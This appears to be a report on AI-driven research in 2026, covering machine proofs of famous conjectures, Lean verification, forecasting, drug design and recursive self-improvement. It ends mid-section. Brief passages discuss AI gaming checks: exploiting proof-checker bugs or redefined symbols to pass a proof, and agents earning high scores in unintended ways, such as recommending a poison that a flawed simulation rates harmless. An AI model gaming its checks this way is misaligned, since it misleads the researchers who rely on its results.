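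## What cheap machine reasoning has done in mathematics and in the laboratory

In 2026 AI systems moved from contest problems to open research problems, mostly in mathematics. A mathematician can do a whole piece of research on a computer, but a drug company still has to treat patients and wait for the results. If thinking were the bottleneck everywhere, machine reasoning should have sped up both. If experiments set the pace in the laboratory, it should have helped mathematics much more than medicine. The results so far fit the second prediction better, although part of the difference comes from the kinds of problems people give to AI.

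### What the machines proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had found a flow that does. The models took 88 hours, according to Mukunda, and DeBardeleben reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents took part. In OpenAI's proof a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who used AI heavily, proved the stronger result that a flow can blow up with no outside force.

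Tao (2026) explains the method that Alpöge and Buckmaster had used in September for several related equations. The method, which builds on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, starts with a flow and adds small ripples. The flow amplifies the ripples until they dominate, and then they amplify a still finer set. As a simplified example, suppose that each round of amplification doubles the top speed and takes half as long as the one before. If the first round takes one second, infinitely many rounds take only two seconds, and by then the speed has passed every limit.

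For the November result, they instead used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact flow exists close to it. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that experts had expected this approach might work.

None of this will change how engineers design aircraft. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that people who simulate fluids, such as weather forecasters, already know from experience what their methods can and can't do.

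OpenAI's models have proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Waves can briefly combine into a very high peak, and the conjecture limits how much they can do so over a stretch of time. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

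The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Alpöge and Claude took an argument that works in a simpler setting and spent months extending it to ordinary whole numbers. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the proof uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years (cited in Torres's 2026 digest, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The invariant subspace problem has a much shorter solution. A linear operator is a rule that moves all the points of a space in a regular way, for example by turning or stretching it. In three dimensions, every linear operator keeps the points of at least one line through the centre on that line, as a spinning globe does with its axis. Mathematicians wanted to know whether an operator on an infinite-dimensional space must also keep the points of some smaller part of the space within that part. On 2 December Anthropic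 posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, describing an operator that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that an internal model found the argument and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

An Anthropic model similarly surprised theoretical computer scientists by refuting two common assumptions about how quickly problems can be solved. The obvious methods for checking whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero take about *n*² steps, and many researchers assumed that no method could bring the exponent below 2. They assumed the same about an exponent of 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) simplifies and strengthens the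 model's proof, giving exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first improvement would save about 1% of the steps if the new method had no extra overhead. The results' importance is theoretical, because researchers had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard.

One of the year's results came closer to practical use. Anthropic reported on 30 November that a Claude model had found a faster way for a quantum computer to attack some lattice problems, the kind of mathematics behind new encryption standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the American standards, but the group expects the attack to improve.

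P versus NP, the most famous question in the field, was still open in early December. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all experts think the answer is no, but they disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. Scott Aaronson wrote in November that a proof now felt near. Lance Fortnow wrote in December that no good approach exists and that he expects no proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

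### How often it works

Famous successes don't show how often AI succeeds, because companies seldom announce failures. OpenAI's October release is more useful because the company also gave the number of attempts. DeBardeleben reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, or about one family for every 11 problems. An average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot. Other counts of the release differ. Torres cites a figure of 377 results, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, gives 706.

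A rate of one in 11 could be astonishing or modest, depending on the problems. Some open problems have defeated generations of experts, while others were posed at the end of a little-read paper and have stayed open because nobody tried to solve them. The rate may also fall a little, since some of the results have no formal proof and may contain errors.

Graph records give another rate. The degree–diameter problem asks for the largest network possible given a limit on the number of links at each point and a limit on the number of steps between any two points. If the limits are three links and two steps, each point can reach at most three others in one step and six more in two, so the network can have at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 points. A ten-point network that meets these limits exists. For most larger cases nobody knows the maximum, and mathematicians keep a public table of the largest networks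 found so far for 126 combinations of the two limits.

The table gained 192 new records between 1 January and 7 October 2026, in 80 of its 126 cells. DeBardeleben cautions that the older history of the table is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was responsible. The problem also suits AI about as well as any research problem can, because one program proposes a network and another checks it almost at once by counting the steps between every pair of points.

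### Greater ability or more hours?

These problems may have needed more ability than people have, or just more hours of expert attention than they had received. If they lacked only time, a larger number of ordinary mathematicians would have solved them too.

Many of the problems in the October release seem to have stayed open because specialists had spent too little time on them. A problem that takes a model three hours may never have had the full attention of a good specialist. Howlett (2026), in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery*, reported in May that hardly any mathematicians were attempting even the Riemann hypothesis. But they stayed away mainly because it looked hopeless, so in this case the lack of attention is partly a sign of how hard the problem was.

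If all 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof for all 88 hours, they spent 880,000 hours on it, as much as 20 full-time specialists work in 22 years. That is an upper limit, and an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's. Still, few groups of people can ever have spent that long on one approach to one problem.

For the invariant subspace problem, by contrast, labour was probably not the main obstacle. Experts had worked on it for decades, and if they had mainly lacked labour, somebody should have found the five-page solution long ago. Perhaps they spent too much of their effort trying to prove the opposite, but choosing the wrong direction for decades is more a failure of judgement than a lack of time.

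Breadth of knowledge seems to have mattered most for the Riemann hypothesis. If the proof really uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years, it is a clear example of the burden of knowledge, because few people, if any, know everything in it, and it includes mathematics that Alpöge himself had not mastered.

The human contribution is hard to separate from the machine's. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that Alpöge and Buckmaster worked on their fluid problem with AI tools for almost a year before a breakthrough on 15 August. Also in August, Anthropic reported that Claude, when asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, didn't resolve it but found a new partial result about the zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns. Claude recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Three months later, with an expert choosing the direction, Claude had helped to produce a full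 proof. The expert's direction may explain the progress, or the model may have improved in the meantime. By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to Torres's summary of a Quanta Magazine article.

Williams reports that skilled forecasters had put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at 10%. The Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes are two of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", and De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess. Deep Blue relied on sheer search, so although the comparison with chess suggests that the machines won by being better, enough hours of machine reasoning may look just like greater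 ability from outside.

Many of the lesser problems had probably gone unsolved for lack of attention, while the two or three most famous probably needed a mix of breadth, persistence and judgement that no person or team had brought together. Either way, thinking was the bottleneck in these parts of mathematics. Apart from the AI itself, no new instrument built in 2026 made the proofs possible.

### Where the work piled up

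Checking used to be a slow part of mathematics, and it became much faster. Experts usually need months to verify an important proof, as Yates points out. The Riemann proof took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
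2. The 17 million lines of code compile without errors. Dozens of people tried it and got the same result.
3. The code proves exactly that statement. Two separate tools compared the theorem at the end of the proof with the one in Mathlib.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, went through the whole proof.

The third check guards against redefined symbols. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that someone can make a hard theorem trivially true in Lean by redefining a symbol. For example, if "prime" were redefined to mean "equal to 7", many conjectures about primes would be easy to prove.

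The fourth guards against bugs in the checker itself. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), such bugs were rare until 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people began to worry that an AI would exploit a bug instead of doing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has never seen an AI do this unless asked to. He wrote a new checker anyway, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false argument, and it was ready just in time for the Riemann proof.

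AI has also made translating a proof into Lean faster and cheaper. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page paper, at 800 hours a page. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because it sets hours of human labour against elapsed time. If 1,000 agents shared the job, they worked 17,000 hours in total. That would still be about an eighth of the human figure, and would cost a small fraction of the wages.

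However, a formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written one is right. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still true, because Lean has checked a proof of it. But someone who reads the written proof to learn why the theorem is true may be studying a different argument from the one Lean checked. Torres also notes that, as of 12 November, nobody had run the full set of checks on many of OpenAI's October results.

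Human reading is now the slowest step, because proving and checking have become so much faster. Tao ranks the three results that Alpöge announced on 20 November by how well people have digested them. The first, a blow-up proof for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, is a readable paper. The Navier–Stokes proof is technically readable, but someone still has to write it up properly. The Riemann proof exists only as code.

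A hard problem is useful partly because people who try to solve it invent methods that also work on other problems. Tao also fears that a mostly machine-made solution could remove this benefit, since few people will spend years on a question that already has an answer.

People can sometimes clear the backlog quickly. When Alpöge published an earlier AI-assisted result with a poor write-up, Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois wrote a note that streamlined the argument, according to Quanta Magazine. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof. Tao has also proposed using AI to help people understand mathematics instead of replacing them, and he set out a first test problem in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (October 2026).

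AI can also speed up the checking of proofs. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another Stanford mathematician had been reading it for months and thought it looked good so far. About eight hours after the draft went online, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

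But the volume of papers keeps growing, and not only in mathematics. Monthly submissions to arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, according to its *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). From 1 October, arXiv limited each person to two papers a month. Submissions rose again that month, to 42,152 (Times Higher Education, 2026).

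The supply of human readers may shrink at the same time, because people who expect to leave a field have less reason to spend years learning to understand its proofs. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and young researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months, and nearly all of them answered before OpenAI's October release.

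### Physics with and without data

Some theoretical physics is as easy to do on a computer as mathematics. Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in *TheoPhysEval*. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions.

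Each of these calculations had a definite answer that follows from accepted theory, but physicists' biggest questions are about which theory to accept. Most physicists, for example, infer from the way galaxies move that the universe contains far more matter than anyone can see, and they have many theories about what it is. AI can now cheaply work out what each theory predicts for a particular detector, though someone still has to build the detector and wait for a signal. Such predictions could help physicists choose which detector to build, but the 49 correct answers don't show how much time that would save, because the test didn't include choosing an experiment.

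### When other people have already collected the data

AI has done very well in some physical sciences, and weather forecasting is the clearest case. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's model now forecasts a storm three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead (AFP, 2026, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*). The meteorologist Michael Lowry reports that, in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well (2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*).

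The extra day gives people more time to leave, but it depends on data that others spent decades collecting with satellites, aircraft and buoys. When Google DeepMind introduced its cyclone model in 2025, it said that the training data included nearly 5,000 storms from the previous 45 years. An AI that thought a thousand times faster would not have had more hurricanes to learn from, and each new season adds only a few dozen worldwide.

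Protein structure prediction has a similar history. A protein is a long chain that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists used to work out these shapes only by laborious methods, such as firing X-rays at protein crystals, because computer predictions had little success (Jedlička 2026, *Quo Vadis?*). AlphaFold, also from Google DeepMind, was trained on more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had determined since the 1970s. The company has since released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

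Biologists who use AlphaFold seem to do more experiments on protein structure, even though the tool predicts those structures. In *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (2025), Google DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, which found that these biologists submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. One likely reason is that a good prediction makes X-ray data easier to interpret. The most active laboratories may also have been the quickest to adopt AlphaFold, so the tool may explain only part of the difference. Still, the finding suggests that AlphaFold's predictions made experiments more productive without replacing them.

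In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for new enzymes and had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The agents searched for up to 20,000 hours in total, about as many hours as one person works in ten years. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN (2026) that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

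Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see those conversations. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. But if both accounts are accurate, a human team had made the same discovery without 950 agents, so the discovery was within human ability and AI mainly made it faster.

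The search covered only DNA that laboratories had already sequenced. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. To find out, biologists have to do the slow work of making the enzymes, putting them in cells and seeing what happens.

AI can take over some of that work too. Jedlička describes "self-driving" laboratories, in which an AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. The robots can work through the night, but they can't make cells grow faster. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses in biomedicine but relies on people to test them. DeBardeleben notes that experts chose which of its proposals were tested in the laboratory.

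### AI-designed drugs

AI can speed up the design of a drug, but testing the drug still takes years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to target in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and then to design a drug against it, now called rentosertib. The project began in 2019 and produced a drug candidate in about 18 months. The first trial results on whether the drug helps patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025.

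The trial gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Larger and longer trials are still needed. If AI had designed the drug instantly, these results would have arrived only a year and a half sooner.

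Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted trials that had finished by the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs tested in the first phase, which mostly tests safety, 21 passed, well above the usual rate. Of the ten tested in the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, four passed, which is about average.

With only ten drugs, two more successes would change the result substantially. But the pattern makes sense if AI is good at designing molecules and no better than people at knowing which biological process causes a disease. A molecule can act on its target as intended and still not help the patient if the target is the wrong protein. Better reasoning might identify the right protein if the evidence is already in published data. Otherwise, someone has to run experiments to find it.

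Some of these drugs have got further. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported success in two large final-stage trials of zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. Chemists found it using both machine learning and computer simulations of physics, so how much credit AI deserves depends on whether the simulations count as AI.

### Why easily checked problems can mislead

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and its answers are also easier to check than those in drug development. A computer can mark a mathematical answer right or wrong within minutes or hours, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and the model can correct itself as it works. It is therefore hard to tell which difference explains why AI has done so well in mathematics. Mukunda makes the related point that intelligence gets used first where feedback is fastest, so the remaining problems are ones where intelligence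 is less valuable.

A better test would be work that needs no laboratory but has no automatic check, such as deciding which new concepts a field needs or which theorem is worth proving. In most of the 2026 results, people had chosen the question, often decades earlier. Williams raises the possibility that a model could solve the Riemann hypothesis but do poorly at most things outside abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and would struggle to plan a wedding. AI is very good at forecasting hurricanes, which is a problem about the physical world, but one where the data already exist and forecasts can be checked within days. This suggests that the supply of data and the speed of feedback matter more than whether a subject is physical.

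The comparison is also unfair to laboratory science because its results come from older AI. The invariant subspace proof that Anthropic published came from a model that was new in 2026, whereas rentosertib came from systems that Insilico was using in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Today's models may choose much better drug targets, but nobody can know yet. If a company started a similar project in November 2026 with the best model available, and the trials took as long, the first evidence of whether the drug works would appear in about 2033.

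## Do AI systems escape human limits or inherit them?

Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so they could pick up the habits and mistakes of human scientists. Machines also have limits of their own. They may beat people at only some kinds of thinking, and they may produce results that nobody can understand or check. Any of these problems would make AI less able to remove the human limit than its record in mathematics suggests.

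### Where scientists who use AI look

If AI tools steer scientists towards the same questions, science as a whole could narrow even while each scientist gets more done. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology (*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, 2024). They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, about 311,000 papers (0.75%) in which researchers had used AI.

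In one study, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But AI papers as a group covered a narrower range of topics. The study placed papers in an abstract space, with similar topics close together, and random batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of that space than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines studied. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were working on the same popular problem without using each other's results.

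A narrowing of 4.63% is small next to a threefold rise in output. The comparison uses batches of equal size, so if AI users write three papers for every one that others write, they could still cover more ground in total. The team also admits that it can't fully show that AI caused these differences.

The narrowing is most likely due to the availability of data, not imitation of human thought. Hao and colleagues found that how much AI researchers used on a topic depended heavily on the amount of available data and hardly at all on the topic's popularity or funding. Many of the papers used older methods, such as programs that sort measurements into categories, which don't learn from human writing. AI seems to draw scientists towards questions with plenty of data and away from those with little, such as how some natural phenomena began. More capable models won't change that unless someone collects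 the missing data.

### If everyone asks the same model

Suppose 100 research groups work on a problem, and each has a 2% chance of thinking of the right approach. If they think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. If they all ask the same model, which also has a 2% chance of finding the right approach, and it gives them all the same answer, the chance is 2%.

Using several models helps only if their answers differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared different language models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, each with many possible good answers. The models' answers were often strikingly similar and sometimes shared whole phrases.

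Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question will look somewhat alike. If one model compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief, both answers are still about time. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% passed the earlier paper's threshold for similarity. The pairs in the earlier paper passed it two to three times as often, so sharing a question explains much of their similarity but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

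A single system can also run short of new directions. In *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination*, Pal, Sourav and colleagues (2026) trained models to map how concepts are connected before proposing a hypothesis. On 100 questions about materials and mechanics, their answers were two to three times as varied as those of comparison models. But DeBardeleben describes how the same system ran out of new directions after a few hundred rounds.

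An AI system restricted to existing concepts could still spend a very long time proposing ideas that nobody has thought of, because those concepts can be combined in so many ways. A thousand concepts can form about 166 million groups of three.

Models also repeat human errors. In one case that Jedlička recounts, a made-up disease called "bixonimania" appeared in papers under the name of a researcher who doesn't exist. Several chatbots presented it as real, and so did researchers who relied on them. Google's Co-Scientist draws mainly on open-access papers, some of which report results that nobody can reproduce. Derek Lowe, who writes about drug research, argues that one of its supposedly new ideas for treating leukaemia had already been studied.

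### Building a machine to avoid the crowd

In the 1980s the information scientist Donald Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked thick blood to Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, while another reported that fish oil thins blood. Nobody in either field was reading the other's papers. Swanson suggested treating the disorder with fish oil, and later experiments supported the idea.

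Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, turned this into a method for finding hypotheses that scientists are unlikely to reach by themselves. They call such hypotheses "alien". The method has five steps:

1. Take the papers published before a chosen date and build a network that links each one to its authors and to the materials and properties it mentions. For medicine, the materials are drugs and the properties are the diseases they might treat.
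2. Score how plausible each drug is as a treatment for a disease, by how closely the published text relates the two.
3. Measure the shortest path between the drug and the disease through the network. A short path means that somebody probably knows about both. A long one means that few people, if any, are in a position to connect them.
4. Put the two scores on the same scale and combine them. A setting called β (beta) controls how much the path counts.
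5. Propose the 50 drugs with the highest combined scores.

At β = 0, only plausibility counts. Negative values favour ideas that scientists are likely to have anyway, and positive values favour ideas they are likely to miss. For positive values, a simplified version of the score is

$$\beta\times\text{distance}+(1-\beta)\times\text{plausibility}$$

The table applies it to three imaginary drugs.

| Drug | Plausibility | Distance | Score at β = 0 | At β = 0.2 | At β = 0.9 |
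|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, promising and familiar | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| B, promising but remote | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| C, remote and implausible | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.91 |

An ordinary search picks drug A, which researchers would probably have tried soon. If the search slightly favors drugs that researchers are less likely to try, it picks drug B. If it favors them too strongly, it picks drug C, which is nonsense.

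Sourati and Evans first checked that the network could predict what scientists would do. Using papers from before the pandemic, it listed drugs that might treat or prevent Covid. Up to 38% of them entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% of those chosen from the text of papers alone. A drug counted as a success if it entered a trial, whatever the trial found, so the test measured how well the network predicted which drugs scientists would try rather than which would work. A system needs to make such predictions if it is to avoid suggesting what scientists would already try.

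Sourati and Evans generated most of the alien hypotheses from research available in 2001, then compared them with what scientists later published. As β rose, scientists published fewer of the proposed links and usually took longer to find the ones they did. To judge the unpublished links, Sourati and Evans used theoretical models that they hadn't used to choose them, which was possible for about 45% of the properties. For materials that turn heat into electricity, for example, they used calculations from quantum physics. For drugs, they checked how close a drug's targets were to the disease in the network of interacting proteins.

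Scientists' chances of finding a proposal dropped sharply once β rose above zero, but the theoretical scores stayed high until β reached about 0.4. In the cases examined, the average score rose above that of real published discoveries before it fell. The best results mostly came with β between 0.2 and 0.3.

This is good evidence that a machine can learn from human papers without copying human habits of attention. It is weaker evidence that the proposals are right, because nobody made the materials or gave the drugs to patients for the study. The scoring also relied on human theories, so a discovery that contradicted them would have scored badly.

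The limit these models overcome is also mostly social. Any pharmacologist could understand the suggestion that a certain drug might treat a certain disease. It is alien only because no one who knows about the drug works on the disease. In an earlier version of the work, *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, Sourati and Evans (2021) suggested going further, to ideas too complicated for people to search through, such as cocktails of many drugs. Four thousand approved drugs can form almost 11 billion three-drug cocktails. They have not yet built such a system, and laboratories could test only a tiny fraction of its proposals.

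### Learning from results instead of people

An AI system that can check its own answers doesn't have to imitate human reasoning. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier.

Some research programs work in a similar way, although they start from human knowledge. DeBardeleben describes two, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. In both, a language model writes a program, a computer runs it and scores the result, and the model tries to improve on the best attempts. FunSearch made the biggest advance in 20 years on one version of the cap set problem, which asks how many points you can choose in a many-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 ×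 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual school method takes 64, and the previous record of 49 had stood for 56 years.

The language model may reproduce the prejudices of the people whose writing it was trained on, but the system scores programs by how well they work, so it keeps an ugly or unfashionable program if it works better. Jedlička concludes that results like these refute the strongest form of the claim that models only recombine their training data. These results matter more for the claim that the human brain limits progress than the alien hypotheses do, because the programs improved on methods that experts had been trying to beat for decades.

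However, the system is only as good as its score. A proof checker or a count of multiplications is nearly impossible to fool, but a simulated patient is easier to fool. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding unexpected ways to earn a high score without doing what the designers wanted. If a simulation wrongly treats some poison as harmless, an AI that searches thoroughly is likely to find that poison and recommend it. Automatic checking therefore frees AI from human habits most completely in mathematics and programming, and much less in medicine.

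### Limits that no mind can avoid

Developers could run short of the chips, electricity or data that training requires. Jedlička mentions the fear of a "data wall", when there is too little good new text to keep models improving at the same rate. Self-checking systems partly avoid this, since they can produce as many correct proofs or working programs as their computing power allows.

More data also doesn't help if it is the wrong kind. Tomašev and colleagues point out that old records show which things occur together but usually not which causes which. If patients on an expensive drug live longer, the drug may be working, or the people who can afford it may have been healthier to begin with. An AI system could read every medical record and still need a trial to find out which explanation is right.

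In chaotic systems, small measurement errors grow and limit how far ahead anyone can predict. Suppose that any error in measuring today's weather doubles every two days. Measuring a thousand times as accurately would then extend a useful forecast by only 20 days, and a more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements could not get past the limit they set. Human forecasters had not reached that limit, however, since AI recently extended hurricane forecasts by about a day.

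For some problems, the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If each extra item on a list doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. Finding the shortest route through a large number of towns seems to be this kind of problem, although nobody has proved that a quick method is impossible. But people seldom need the perfect answer, and delivery companies do well with routes that are nearly the shortest. Real cases also often have patterns that the hardest possible cases lack. Computer scientists have proved that finding a protein's best shape is very hard in simplified models, yet AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many real proteins well.

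All these limits constrain people too, usually more tightly. They are good reasons not to expect a superintelligence to forecast the weather a year ahead, but they don't suggest that human brains are close to the best possible minds.

### Is there a scale to climb?

In The Technium, Kevin Kelly questions whether "smarter than humans" means anything. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects that AI will also be better than people in some ways and worse in others, and that its main value will come from thinking differently.

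Current AI systems are uneven in roughly this way. DeBardeleben cites research by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI helped people with one task and made them worse at another that looked similar. Jedlička describes tests in which leading models that did well on isolated questions had more trouble forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting the results as part of a longer project.

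But to remove a bottleneck, a machine only needs to be better than people at whatever is holding a field back, and several specialised machines could share the work. Kelly also argues that no mind can be good at everything, because designers always have to trade one ability for another. That argument looks less convincing than it did, because in 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model, not one built for mathematics, solved a well-known geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős.

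Kelly is probably right that every kind of intelligence has a maximum. Humans could already be at it, as he suggests, but that would be a strange coincidence. Human brains stopped growing because of food, childbirth and the speed of nerves, none of which would stop an engineer from building a better machine.

### When people can't keep up

Even if machines escape every human limit, people still have to decide what to do with the machines' discoveries. Hope, Downey and colleagues (2022), in *A Computational Inflection for Scientific Discovery*, point out that one database of biomedical papers grows by over a million a year, while the human mind stays the same. Someone who read eight papers every working day would read about 2,000 a year, or 0.2% of that year's new papers. AI that produces discoveries faster makes it even harder to keep up. DeBardeleben notes that a team of AI agents can make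 thousands of decisions between human checks, and that overloaded reviewers may approve everything.

People may also fail to notice that they don't understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe three illusions that AI could encourage:

- Scientists think they can explain something because a model predicts it accurately.
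- They think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can test.
- They think that AI has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the people who built it.

In "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (2024), Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett fear that science will "produce more but understand less". They also argue that better models won't solve the problem and could make it worse, because people will trust those models more.

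The psychology behind the first illusion is well supported. In one experiment, people who heard that scientists understood a phenomenon felt they understood it better themselves, though they had learned nothing about it. In others, people who looked things up online mistook what they found for their own knowledge. But most of this evidence comes from non-scientists, and scientists have colleagues and rivals who try to catch their mistakes. The illusion also arises when scientists rely on each other, as nearly all of them do.

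A shortage of people who can check results could be more serious. In the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. Junior scientists learn to recognise a suspicious result partly by doing routine work and making mistakes. If AI does that work, fewer experts may be able to tell when a machine is wrong in 20 years' time.

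AI can help people understand as well as overwhelm them. Hope and colleagues built Bridger, a tool that introduces researchers to others who work on similar problems with very different methods. It led one researcher in human-centred AI to useful ideas in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Readers can also use a model to explain a long argument at whatever level they need, though they then have to trust the explanation.

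As with quantum mechanics, people can often use a discovery without understanding it, as long as they can test it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain. But if a machine designs a nuclear waste store that has to last 10,000 years, nobody can test it for that long first. People would have to trust the machine's reasoning or take the time to follow it, and if they had to follow it, progress would again be only as fast as people can think.

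## Can AI that improves AI outrun harder problems?

Human brains change little from one generation to the next, but AI models already do some of the research that produces their successors. If better models speed up that research, a rising limit could replace the fixed limit of the human brain. This cycle of AI doing the research that produces better AI is called recursive self-improvement, and Good's intelligence explosion is its extreme case.

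AI research also gets harder as it goes on, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Each new model is better at research than the last, but progress speeds up only if the models improve faster than the research gets harder.

### The growth law with a loop in it

In Charles Jones's growth law, *S* is research effort, λ is how much extra researchers add, and β is how fast problems get harder. Let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model, so the number of AI researchers doubles. Once AI does all the research, *S* is therefore proportional to *A*, and the law becomes

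$$g = k \times A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where *g* is the growth rate of *A* and *k* is a constant. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller.

Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 7%. If β is 1, each doubling cuts it by about a quarter. The table shows how long each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

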